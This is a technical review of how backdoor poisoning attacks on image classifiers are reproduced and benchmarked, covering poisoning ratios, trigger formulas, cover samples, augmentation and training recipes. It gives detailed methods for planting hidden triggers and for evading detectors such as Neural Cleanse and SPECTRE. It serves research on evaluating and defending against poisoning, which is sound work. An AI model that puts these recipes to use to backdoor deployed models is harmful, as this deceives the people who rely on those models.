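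Tajalli and colleagues lowered the poisoning ratio of their clean-label attacks to stay within the limit set by the size of the target class. Other attacks poisoned 5% of the training set, but the clean-label attacks poisoned 0.7% of CIFAR-100 and 0.4% of Tiny ImageNet. This is a sensible choice, but neither the share of the training set nor the share of the target class stays constant across datasets. The attacks poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10, 70% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on Tiny ImageNet. A paper should therefore state the number of poisoned images and the size of the target class, so that readers can work out either percentage.

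### Losing a class at 10%

Even a possible poisoning ratio can be a bad choice. Barni and colleagues warned that if the attacker poisons too much of the target class, the network will rely on the trigger and fail to learn what the class looks like. The trigger should be enough to produce the target label, but the network should still recognize the class without it.

BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 results at a 10% poisoning ratio appear to show this failure. Clean accuracy was 84.48% with SIG and 84.59% with the label-consistent attack, compared with 93.65% for the benchmark's clean model. At a 5% ratio, it was 93.64% and 93.29%, respectively, so nearly all of the drop occurred when poisoning increased from half of the target class to all of it.

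The size of the drop suggests that the network no longer recognises airplanes without the trigger. The clean model classifies 9,365 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. If it is about as accurate on airplanes as on the other classes, about 937 of those are airplanes. Losing all of them would leave 8,428 correct, or 84.3%, which is within about 0.3 points of both measured values. The measured values may be slightly higher because a network that never labels a clean picture "airplane" cannot mislabel a bird as an airplane.

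The settings fit this explanation. The target is class 0, airplanes, and 10% of the 50,000 training pictures is 5,000, which is every airplane in the training set, so the network never sees an airplane without the trigger. The same supplement requires the number of poisoned pictures to be smaller than the number of pictures in the target class, and 10% does not meet this condition.

Two other results support this. Turner and colleagues saw the effect directly when they poisoned 100% of a class and the model got every clean picture of that class wrong. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a different type of network, which reached 96.56% accuracy on clean data. Nine tenths of that is 86.9%, and the transformer scored 87.01% with SIG and 86.87% with the label-consistent attack. With Blended at the same 10% ratio, it scored 96.47%.

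This is still an inference, because the published tables do not report accuracy by class. Anyone with the trained model could check it by counting how many of the 1,000 clean test airplanes the model classifies correctly.

If the inference is right, these two runs are poor examples of a backdoor, since a victim who tested the model on ordinary airplanes would notice at once. They also distort comparisons, because a reader could attribute the nine-point loss to SIG's trigger when it comes from the ratio. The ratio also affects how well defences appear to work. Fine-tuning the SIG model on a small clean dataset raised clean accuracy from 84.48% to 90.80% at the 10% ratio, but lowered it from 93.64% to 92.84% at 5%. The gain at 10% probably comes from the network relearning to recognise airplanes.

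### Narcissus

The label-consistent attack and SIG both start from an arbitrary trigger and make the network learn it. Zeng and colleagues blamed this arbitrariness for the large number of poisoned pictures that earlier clean-label attacks needed, and computed the trigger from the target class instead. The attacker trains a stand-in classifier, using public pictures related to the task and examples of the target class, and then searches for one small pattern δ that makes it more certain of the target label t:

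$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_t} L(f(x+\delta), t)$$

D_t is the attacker's set of target-class pictures, and f is the stand-in classifier. To hide the class, the label-consistent attack alters each picture separately so that the loss of f is as high as possible. Narcissus instead finds a single pattern that minimises this loss, to exaggerate the class. The attacker then adds that pattern to a few target-class pictures and supplies them to the victim.

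Narcissus also needs no training pictures from classes other than the target, whereas the label-consistent attack needs them to train its separate classifier. A rebuild of Narcissus that trains the stand-in model on the victim's full dataset gives the attacker more information than the original design allows.

The paper's headline poisoning ratio is 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. These figures are equivalent only for a dataset with ten equal classes, such as CIFAR-10, where both mean 25 images. On Tiny ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues also poisoned 0.05% of the training set, which is 10% of a class in that dataset, and reached an ASR of 85.81%. Earlier clean-label attacks reached at most 1.72% at that ratio.

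Researchers who rebuild the attack also have to state which version of the trigger they use. The basic version contains strong high-frequency traces, which a simple frequency-based detector finds. Zeng and colleagues made a smoother version to avoid this, so testing a detector on one version does not show how it would perform on the other.

BackdoorBench's 2022 settings list does not include Narcissus. Tajalli and colleagues ported the attack to the BackdoorBench codebase themselves. They trained a ResNet-18 on four datasets, including Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the largest change to any pixel value, converted to a 0–255 scale.

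| Dataset | ASR at 0.3% | Share of target class at 0.3% | ASR at the higher ratio | Largest change, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 3% | 100% (at 5%) | 16 / 48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.1% | 30% | 70.9% (at 0.7%) | 16 / 48 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% | 60% | 98.8% (at 0.4%) | 51 / 150 |
| Imagenette | 13.6% | About 3% | 86.1% (at 5%) | 16 / 48 |

The share of the class that was poisoned does not explain these results, since the attack poisoned ten times as large a share on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 and succeeded a third as often. The high score on Tiny ImageNet is not comparable with the others, because the trigger there was about three times as strong. Each figure comes from a single training run. The results are good evidence that success on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee success on other datasets, but weak evidence about which property of a dataset makes the attack fail.

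On every dataset, the trigger was about three times as strong at test time as in the training pictures. Chen and colleagues used the same tactic with their Hello Kitty trigger. When Turner and colleagues trained with a faint corner pattern and tested with the full-strength one, every ASR that had been above 20% rose to nearly 100%.

A paper must therefore say which trigger each number describes. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a structural similarity (1 for identical pictures) of 0.82 between clean pictures and those with the faint training trigger. This score is relevant to claims that the attack evades inspection of the training data. With the stronger test trigger, the similarity was 0.53, which is the score relevant to claims that the attack goes unnoticed in use. The 98.9% ASR was also measured with the test trigger, so quoting it next to the 0.82 would mix results from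 two different triggers.

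## Rebuilding attacks that control training or add cover samples

TrojanNN, the Input-aware attack, WaNet and BppAttack control training, so a rebuild has to copy the training procedure as well as the trigger. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend only supply data. Like WaNet and the Input-aware attack, they add cover samples, and the number of cover samples strongly affects how well the attacks work.

### TrojanNN

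Like BadNets, TrojanNN (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses a visible patch, but it computes the patch's pattern from a model. According to *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), the attacker starts with a trained model and searches for a pattern that the model can learn easily. The attacker then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to add the backdoor.

The patch is therefore specific to one model. A group that switches networks should compute a new patch, because the old one would be little more than a BadNets patch with an unusual pattern. Training a network from scratch on TrojanNN patches also departs from the original attack, which adds the backdoor to an already trained model. Wu and colleagues class TrojanNN as training-controlled in the extended BackdoorBench. Their 2022 settings list covers only the first eight attacks, so it has no defaults for TrojanNN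 or BppAttack.

### WaNet

For WaNet's slight warping of the picture, Nguyen and Tran draw one warp at random and use it for every triggered picture, in training and in testing. They write the warp M as

$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(\text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s)\big)$$

and build it in these steps:

1. Lay a grid of k×k points over the picture. With their setting of k = 4 there are 16 points. Draw a random horizontal and vertical offset between −1 and 1 for each point, which makes 32 numbers.
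2. Divide the offsets by their average size (ψ) and multiply by the strength s = 0.5. The average size is now 0.5, whatever the draw.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture (↑) by fitting smooth curves between the points. Every pixel now has its own offset, and neighbouring pixels have similar ones.
4. Clip any offset that points outside the picture (φ).
5. Give each pixel the colour that the original picture has at the offset position. If that position lies between pixels, take a weighted average of them.

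For example, if a pixel has a value of 100, the next pixel to the right has a value of 140, and the offset is half a pixel to the right, the first pixel's value becomes 120. A plain blue sky hardly changes, while the edges of objects shift a little. Nguyen and Tran found the effect almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75.

The paper's description implies offsets in pixels, but the PyTorch function that resamples the image takes coordinates from −1 to 1 across the whole image. Passing it an offset of 0.5 without converting would move a pixel by a quarter of the image's width, or 8 pixels on CIFAR-10.

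When Nguyen and Tran trained only on clean and warped pictures, the ASR was about as high as in the final version, but the network had learned small pixel-level traces of the resampling instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign any picture to a given class, detected these models. For "airplane", it found a pattern of a few scattered points.

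They therefore added cover samples, so that each training picture x with label y gets one of three treatments:

$$(x,y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (x,\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\ (W(x,M),\,t) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (W(x,M+\text{noise}),\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.2 \end{cases}$$

Here W applies a warp and t is the target class. On CIFAR-10, this gives an average of 35,000 clean images, 5,000 poisoned images and 10,000 cover samples. The network can fit all three groups only if it responds to M and ignores similar distortions.

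Each cover sample uses the trigger warp plus noise, which is a separate random value for every pixel. A rebuild that instead draws a new smooth warp for each cover sample teaches the network a different distinction. The paper's text describes the noise as Gaussian, but its formula draws the noise from the range −1 to 1.

Wu and colleagues list a "cross ratio" of 2 for WaNet but don't list a noise share. If the cross ratio is the number of cover samples per poisoned image, it matches the original, where 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. On that reading, the benchmark reproduces the original shares at a 10% poisoning ratio and uses 2,500 poisoned images with 5,000 cover samples at 5%. Someone who lowered the poisoned share to 0.05 but left the noise share at 0.2 would double the cross ratio to 4. The poisoning ratio also understates how much of the data the attack alters, since WaNet at 10% changes 30% of the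 training images.

On CIFAR-10, WaNet reached an ASR of 99.55% with a clean accuracy of 94.15%, and the network correctly classified 93.55% of images with noisy warps. Eight random warps gave an average ASR of 99.40% with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the choice of warp hardly affects ASR. However, Tajalli and colleagues saw much larger differences between training seeds.

### The Input-aware attack

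Nguyen and Tran's earlier Input-aware attack gives each image its own visible trigger and trains the trigger generator together with the classifier. SSBA also gives each image its own trigger, but it uses an encoder that finishes training before the poisoning starts.

The generator consists of two networks that both take the picture x as input. One produces a mask, which determines the trigger's position and opacity, and the other produces a pattern, which supplies its colours. The attack combines them with the formula for a BadNets patch, except that the mask and pattern depend on the picture.

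Nguyen and Tran train the mask network alone first to keep the training stable. It trains for 25 passes through the data, and its weights then stay fixed. The pattern network and the classifier then train together until they converge, at about 600 passes.

Wu and colleagues keep the 25 passes and set a mask density of 0.032, which is most likely a target for the average value of the mask. On a 32×32 picture, that would allow about 33 fully opaque pixels or 66 half-transparent ones, compared with nine pixels for the BadNets square. The original paper gives the length and learning rate of the mask phase but no density, so anyone rebuilding the attack needs to get it from the code. The density matters because Wu and colleagues found that the ASR fluctuated a lot with it when no defence was in place. They also list 100 passes for CIFAR-10 but give learning-rate drops for this attack and WaNet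 as late as pass 400, so the actual training length needs checking too.

In the joint phase, 10% of pictures receive their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% receive a trigger that the generator made for a different picture, and they keep their true label. These are the cover samples, and their number corresponds to the benchmark's cross ratio of 1 for this attack. The training also minimises a diversity loss,

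$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}$$

where x and x' are two different pictures and g(x) and g(x') their generated triggers. The loss is large when different pictures get nearly the same trigger.

On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 99.32%, and 88.16% of pictures with somebody else's trigger still received their true class. Nguyen and Tran then removed the two ingredients in turn:

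- **Without cover samples**, clean accuracy and ASR stayed the same, but accuracy on pictures with a borrowed trigger fell to about 10%. Any trigger now worked on any picture, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor easily.
- **Without the diversity loss**, the generator produced one pattern for all pictures. The poisoned images and the cover samples then looked alike but had different labels, and the classifier got stuck at 10% accuracy.
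- **Without either**, the result behaved like an ordinary BadNets model.

A rebuild that omits the cover samples would therefore be a different attack but still pass the usual check of ASR and clean accuracy, and only the borrowed-trigger test would reveal the mistake.

The poisoning ratio also has an unusual meaning in the Input-aware attack. The published algorithm decides whether to poison a picture each time it reaches that picture, so at 10%, each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures appears with its trigger about 60 times over 600 passes. BadNets at 10% puts the patch on the same 5,000 pictures in every pass. Anyone who saves an Input-aware model also has to save both generator networks, because both are needed to make the test triggers.

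### BppAttack

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, used a slight loss of colour depth as the trigger. Each colour channel of an ordinary picture has 256 levels, or 8 bits. The attack moves every value to the nearest of 2^d evenly spaced levels:

$$T(x) = \frac{\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{255}(2^d-1)\right)}{2^d-1}\times 255$$

The default of d = 5 leaves 32 levels about 8.2 apart, so a value of 100 becomes 98.7. Rounding changes a value by at most about 4, compared with 51 for the benchmark's Blended trigger. ASR on CIFAR-10 was high for d up to 6 and fell at d = 7, where rounding changes a value by at most about 1.

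Rounding can turn a smooth sky into visible bands of colour, so the attack uses dithering, which spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours. The printed dithering algorithm mistakenly sets each neighbour to the current pixel's value plus a share of the error, when it should add that share to the neighbour's own value. A literal rebuild would smear each pixel over the next ones. The printed error also has the wrong sign for standard dithering, so a rebuild should use an established implementation.

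Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training has trouble learning such a small change, so they use a special procedure instead. During training, they use projected gradient descent, the search method of the label-consistent attack, to find other small changes that push pictures towards the target class. They treat the changed pictures as negative examples, so that the network ignores these other changes and responds to the rounding. The negative examples serve much the same purpose as WaNet's cover samples. Neural Cleanse flagged a model that Wang and colleagues trained without this procedure, but not one trained with it. This comparison tested detection and does not show how much the ASR depends on the procedure.

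The full attack had an ASR of 99.91% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also asked 40 people to sort triggered traffic signs from clean ones. They were wrong 49.4% of the time, close to guessing. For WaNet, the error rate was 30.9%.

### Running these attacks as plain data poisoning

A benchmark can simplify these attacks by creating the triggered images once, relabelling them and training normally. This version can keep cover samples, because an attacker can supply them as data, but it loses the fresh draws in each training pass, the joint training of generator and classifier, and BppAttack's special loss.

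Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran several attacks this way on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. WaNet needed a poisoning ratio of 2% to reach a worthwhile ASR, while 150 poisoned images, or 0.3%, were enough for most of their other attacks. The Input-aware attack reached an ASR of 97.5% with 150 poisoned images. This attack is meant to make each trigger work only on its own image, and that ASR does not measure whether the triggers still did so.

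Plain poisoning may also make an attack easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. When Qi and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations of the training pictures, WaNet's poisoned pictures formed a visibly separate group. Nguyen and Tran had found that a related test, the spectral signature, could not separate poisoned from clean pictures. Loss of control over training could explain the difference, but the two groups also used different networks and tests. Tajalli and colleagues, who kept control of training, still measured fairly clear separation for WaNet on CIFAR-10. Its silhouette score, which rises as two groups become more distinct, was 0.38 at a 5% poisoning ratio, compared with 0.51 for BadNets.

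Even with the training loop intact, the poisoning ratio depends on details of the code. BackdoorBench's code for WaNet and BppAttack inserts poisoned images batch by batch. With its default batch size of 128, 5% comes to 6.4 images, and rounding down to 6 would give a ratio of 4.7%. Tajalli and colleagues used batches of 100 on CIFAR-10, which makes exactly 5. At 0.3%, a batch of 100 should contain 0.3 poisoned images, so the code has to put one image into three of every ten batches. For these two attacks on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues raised the lower ratio from 0.3% to 2%, because networks have difficulty learning such faint triggers from few examples. Even at 2%, BppAttack's attack success rate was only 69.5%, compared with 99.8% at 5%. In their low-ratio CIFAR-10 results, WaNet and BppAttack therefore had almost seven times as many poisoned images as BadNets.

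### Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend

Some defences train a network on the suspect data and look for pictures within a class that the network represents differently from the rest. Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend to keep poisoned pictures from standing out in this way. In both attacks, the attacker controls only the data and uses weaker, more varied triggers in training than at test time.

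| Setting on CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | One of four patches, at 20% to 50% opacity | A random half of the 16 pieces of Hello Kitty, at 15% opacity |
| Test trigger | Two patches at once, fully opaque | All of Hello Kitty, at 20% opacity |
| Poisoned images | 150 | 150 |
| Cover samples | 300 | 150 |
| ASR with a ResNet-20 | 97.5% | 76.5% |

WaNet's cover samples carry a different warp from its poisoned images, so a network can learn to tell them apart and give each its intended label. In the adaptive attacks, the cover samples carry the same kind of trigger as the poisoned images. For example, the network is trained on two frogs with a faint patch, one labelled "airplane" and the other "frog", and nothing in the trigger explains the difference. It can no longer rely on the trigger alone, which helps the poisoned images blend in but also weakens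 the backdoor.

Qi and colleagues measured this drawback by keeping 150 poisoned images in Adap-Blend and changing the number of cover samples. They also ran SPECTRE, a defence that removes suspicious training images.

| Cover samples | ASR before the defence | Poisoned images that SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
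| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

With 150 poisoned images, the attack's ASR can thus be anywhere between 56.5% and 89.0%, depending on a number that the poisoning ratio does not include. The stronger test trigger also raises the ASR. When Qi and colleagues used the same full trigger in training and testing, the ASR dropped to 52.1%, so a rebuild that reuses an ordinary Blended trigger will look much weaker than the original.

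Whether to count cover samples as poison is also a choice. Qi and colleagues do not count them, because cover samples cannot create a backdoor by themselves, and compare attacks at an equal number of relabelled images. By that count, Adap-Patch poisons 0.3% of CIFAR-10, although it alters 0.9% of the images. The researchers also ran the ordinary attacks with 300 poisoned images to check whether the extra images gave their own attacks an advantage. SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poisoned images in each case.

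The extended BackdoorBench includes Adap-Blend, which Wu and colleagues classify as data poisoning, but it does not include Adap-Patch. Tajalli and colleagues ran both attacks with the original code.

### When more poison lowers the success rate

On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that both adaptive attacks unexpectedly became weaker as the attacker poisoned more images.

| Dataset | Adap-Patch, 0.3% | Adap-Patch, 5% | Adap-Blend, 0.3% | Adap-Blend, 5% |
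|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 30.1% | 87.9% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.0% | 66.7% | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 41.6% | 81.6% | 96.4% |
| Imagenette | 0.6% | 20.2% | 54.4% | 94.9% |

A single unusual training run is unlikely to explain the drop for Adap-Patch. Tajalli and colleagues trained it 15 times at 0.3%, across three target classes, and the lowest ASR was 71.5%. The ResNet-18 result at 5% comes from a single run, but two other networks gave similar values, 28.7% for VGG16 and 23.4% for ViT-Small.

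Tajalli and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and the original paper by Qi and colleagues explains only part of it. When Qi and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images from 50 to 1,000, they increased the cover samples in proportion, using two per poisoned image for Adap-Patch and one for Adap-Blend. At 1,000 poisoned images (2%), the attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues suggest that with so many examples, the network learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the cover samples. That would explain why the attacks were easier to detect, but a stronger signal should raise the ASR rather than lower it.

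A 5% ratio is well beyond the range they tested. If the ratio counts only relabelled images, Adap-Patch has 2,500 poisoned images and 5,000 cover samples, together 15% of the training set. If it counts both, Adap-Patch has about 833 poisoned images and 1,667 cover samples. There are two cover samples for each poisoned image either way, so the explanation cannot simply be that cover samples outnumber poisoned images at 5% but not at 0.3%.

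The absolute numbers may matter instead. At 0.3%, the training set contains about 15 frogs with a patch and the label "airplane", and about 30 with a patch and the label "frog". The network can memorise so few pictures individually, and the much stronger test trigger may then be enough to produce "airplane". At 5%, using the first way of counting, these numbers rise to about 250 and 500, which gives the network enough examples to learn that a frog with a patch is usually still labelled "frog".

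The CIFAR-10 scores fit this account well. In Adap-Patch, a third of the triggered training images have the attacker's label, and the ASR at 5% was 30.1%. In Adap-Blend, half do, and the ASR was 53.9%. The match may be a coincidence, because the CIFAR-100 scores show no such pattern and Adap-Blend reached 83.5% with ViT-Small on CIFAR-10. A direct test would fix the number of poisoned images at 2,500 and vary the number of cover samples, as Qi and colleagues did with 150 poisoned images.

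On the other three datasets, Adap-Patch almost completely failed at 0.3%, so its ASR could only rise. The triggers probably contributed to these failures. On Imagenette, Qi and colleagues had reached an ASR of 85.7% with fully opaque training patches, poisoning 1% of the images and using another 2% as cover samples. Tajalli and colleagues seem to have kept the faint patches, since the largest pixel change they measured in the Imagenette training pictures was about a third of the full range, nearly the same as on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the total change per picture was almost the same as on CIFAR-10, although the pictures have four times as many pixels. The patches apparently kept their size in pixels and so covered only a quarter as much of the picture.

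## Choosing the dataset, model and training recipe

Reproducing an attack also requires a dataset, a model and a training procedure, any of which can determine whether the backdoor works. Most groups use the same few datasets and some version of ResNet-18, but their training procedures differ more than readers might expect from the shared dataset and model names.

### The standard datasets and network

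BackdoorBench uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the clean accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured for four networks trained without an attack.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 43 | 200 |
| Training pictures | 50,000 | 50,000 | 39,209 | 100,000 |
| Test pictures | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,630 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.65% | 70.97% | 98.11% | 57.81% |
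| Accuracy of VGG19-BN | 92.09% | 66.48% | 98.01% | 44.94% |
| Accuracy of ConvNeXt-tiny | 92.4% | 73.46% | 97.60% | 66.11% |
| Accuracy of ViT-B/16 | 96.56% | 84.59% | 98.84% | 76.98% |

PreAct-ResNet18, the benchmark's main network, is a ResNet-18 with the steps inside each block reordered. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that splits the image into 16×16-pixel squares and processes them as a sequence.

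These datasets probably became standard because they require little computation. A 32×32 image has 49 times fewer pixels than a 224×224 one, and the first BackdoorBench needed results for 8,000 combinations of attack, defence and setting. Wu and colleagues attribute the rarity of backdoor tests on the full ImageNet to computing and memory demands. Researchers also reinforce the habit by reusing earlier setups, as Tajalli and colleagues did with BackdoorBench's data processing.

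The networks vary more. Abad and colleagues ran their own tests of defences on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses WRN-16-1, a small residual network, for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for GTSRB. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses two ResNet-18 variants for CIFAR-10, MobileNet for GTSRB and ResNet-34 for Tiny ImageNet. The same name can also refer to different networks. The first BackdoorBench uses a VGG-19 without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, while the extended version uses VGG19-BN, which includes it.

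### The BackdoorBench recipe

Wu and colleagues list these general settings for the 2022 benchmark:

- **Optimiser:** stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005. Momentum carries part of each weight update over into the next, and weight decay keeps the weights small.
- **Batch size:** 128 pictures per update.
- **Length:** 100 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 50 on GTSRB and 200 on Tiny ImageNet.
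- **Learning-rate schedule:** cosine, except on Tiny ImageNet, where the rate drops when progress stalls. Attacks that control training have their own schedules.
- **Target:** class 0 for all pictures.
- **Random seed:** 0.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Under the cosine schedule, the rate in epoch e of E is

$$\eta_e = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi e}{E}\right)$$

so in a run of 100 epochs it falls to half its starting value by epoch 50 and to about 2% by epoch 90. The published list gives neither the starting rate η₀ for the classifier nor the random crops and flips, so a rebuild has to take both from the code.

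Tajalli and colleagues kept the optimiser settings but trained for 200 epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150, and used batches of 100 on CIFAR. Their ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of 94.7% on CIFAR-10, about one point above the benchmark's network. The difference in ASR for BadNets was much larger, although they ran the attack with BackdoorBench's code. At a 5% poisoning ratio, their ASR was 100%, compared with 88.74% in the benchmark. It was still 100% at 0.3%, whereas the benchmark's was 50.06% at 0.5%.

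Patch size probably doesn't explain the gap, because the average pixel change that Tajalli and colleagues measured fits a 3×3 square. Better training in general is also an unlikely explanation, because the two groups report nearly the same results on Blended (99.8% and 99.62% at 5%). Something in the benchmark's training seems to weaken attacks that use a small patch but not those that overlay the whole image. Random crops could be the cause, but nobody has tested this.

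Training length can also favour some attacks. Wu and colleagues found that networks usually fit poisoned images faster than clean ones, so stopping early should reduce clean accuracy more than attack success. BadNets was the exception. Its poisoned images took longer to learn, so a shortened run could make it look weak next to Blended.

The choice of target class made little difference for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10. When Tajalli and colleagues tried classes 0, 1 and 2 at a 5% poisoning ratio, ASR changed by less than one percentage point. The choice matters more on GTSRB, because class 0 has only 210 training images and class 1 has 2,220. A clean-label attack there can poison at most 0.5% of the training set if the target is class 0, and 5.7% if it is class 1.

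### Random crops and flips

Training code for CIFAR-10 commonly adds a four-pixel border to each picture, crops a random 32×32 window, and flips half of the crops left to right. This data augmentation helps the network recognise objects in different positions. If the attacker has already stamped a 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner, the square moves with the picture.

Of the crop's 81 possible windows, 25 (31%) keep the whole square, 24 (30%) keep part of it, and 32 (40%) remove it. Only one window leaves the square where the tester will later put it, and the flip then moves it to the other side half the time. A picture that loses its square keeps its false label, so at a 10% ratio about 2,000 of the 5,000 poisoned pictures have a false label but no square in any given epoch. An overlay on the whole picture loses at most 23% of its area in the same crop.

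Wu and colleagues suggest that networks learn BadNets slowly probably because the patch is too small to withstand the augmentation. They did not test this explanation by switching augmentation off.

Turner and colleagues tested their clean-label attack with and without data augmentation. Without it, the one-corner and four-corner triggers worked about equally well, but with it only the four-corner trigger remained effective. The four-corner pattern looks the same after a flip, and a crop always leaves at least one corner intact. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise found that training choices such as augmentation explained many reported successes.

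Stronger augmentation can act as a defence. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) tested a backdoor attack on a ResNet-18 by adding a 4×4 patch to training pictures of one CIFAR-10 class. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes their labels, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 36%. Mixup, which averages two whole pictures and their labels, did not help, perhaps because the patch stays visible and linked to its class. CutMix also raised validation accuracy by 9%, which suggests a weak baseline, since an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 94% on CIFAR-10. A benchmark that includes CutMix in its standard recipe would therefore test attacks against a defended model.

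### The order of the processing steps

Crops and flips alter the trigger patch only if the code adds the patch to the image before applying them, so a paper should list its processing steps in the order they are applied.

One of the benchmark's results may reflect this order. Wu and colleagues trained BadNets models with the patch in one position and tested them with it in another. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the top-right corner triggered a backdoor trained with the patch in the top-left corner, but a patch in either bottom corner did not. Stamping before a left-right flip would produce this pattern, because the network would see the patch in both top corners during training. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, which would fit if the code flips only CIFAR-10 images. Wu and colleagues do not give this explanation, but readers can check it in the code.

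Enlarging the image raises the same problem. ViT-B/16 takes 224×224 images, so for data-poisoning attacks Wu and colleagues stamp the trigger on the 32×32 image first and then enlarge it sevenfold. A 3×3 patch becomes 21×21, which fills one of the transformer's 16×16 squares and spills into three others. A 3×3 patch added after enlarging would cover only 3.5% of one square, so it would be a different and probably much weaker attack. Enlarging after stamping changes other triggers too. A half-pixel shift from WaNet would become 3.5 pixels, and blending neighbouring pixels would create values between BppAttack's 32 colour levels.

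Normalisation usually comes last. It subtracts each colour channel's average across the dataset and divides by that channel's standard deviation. In CIFAR-10's red channel these are about 0.49 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so white becomes about 2. If code normalises first and then pastes a square with the value 1, the square is light grey instead of white. When a trigger generator worked on ordinary pixel values, Tajalli and colleagues normalised just before the picture entered the network. This order also keeps limits on pixel changes meaningful.

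### Results on other networks

The table compares attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 across networks. The first two columns come from Wu and colleagues at a 10% poisoning ratio, and the others from Tajalli and colleagues at 5%.

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | ViT-B/16, pretrained | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% | 94.11% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
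| Blended | 99.92% | 99.72% | 99.8% | 99.66% | 98.96% |
| WaNet | – | – | 98.5% | 99.40% | 22.12% |
| BppAttack | – | – | 99.8% | 59.52% | 3.47% |
| *Clean accuracy without an attack* | 93.65% | 96.56% | 94.7% | 93.50% | 80.62% |

BadNets and Blended worked on every network, including both transformers. SSBA and the Input-aware attack also worked on ViT-B/16, with attack success rates of 97.58% and 96.28%. WaNet and BppAttack largely failed on ViT-Small. BppAttack's success rate there was 3.47%, so the network probably learned no backdoor. Even without one, a network that gets about 19% of clean pictures wrong, with its errors spread evenly over nine classes, would assign about 2% of clean pictures to the target class.

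These failures do not show that transformers resist faint triggers. Tajalli and colleagues trained ViT-Small from scratch, and it reached a clean accuracy of only 80.62%, so it had not learned the ordinary task well either. Wu and colleagues started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, but their published ViT-B/16 results do not include WaNet or BppAttack. A fair test would run both attacks on the same transformer with and without pretraining.

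Pretraining can affect attack success on other networks too. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023), Abad and colleagues found that backdoors are easier to plant when the network trains from scratch. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) starts from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because training from scratch gives poor clean accuracy. The reason is sensible, but pretraining means the paper's results are not directly comparable with those from the benchmark's standard recipe.

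The evidence on convolutional networks is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack were generally weaker on VGG19-BN than on networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. They suggest that these connections may amplify the backdoor's signal. The BppAttack result for VGG16 fits this idea, but the WaNet result does not. Abad and colleagues found that the best position and colour for a patch depended on both the dataset and the network.

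### Results on other datasets

A high poisoning ratio can hide differences between datasets. At 5%, BadNets and Blended reached an ASR of at least 98.9% on all four datasets that Tajalli and colleagues used. At 0.3%, the results spread out:

| Dataset | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94.0% | 84.2% |
| Imagenette | 86.7% | 73.5% |

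The datasets also differ in size, so a poisoning ratio of 0.3% means 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 300 on Tiny ImageNet, but fewer than 30 on Imagenette. The low scores on Imagenette may therefore be due more to the small number of examples than to the kind of image.

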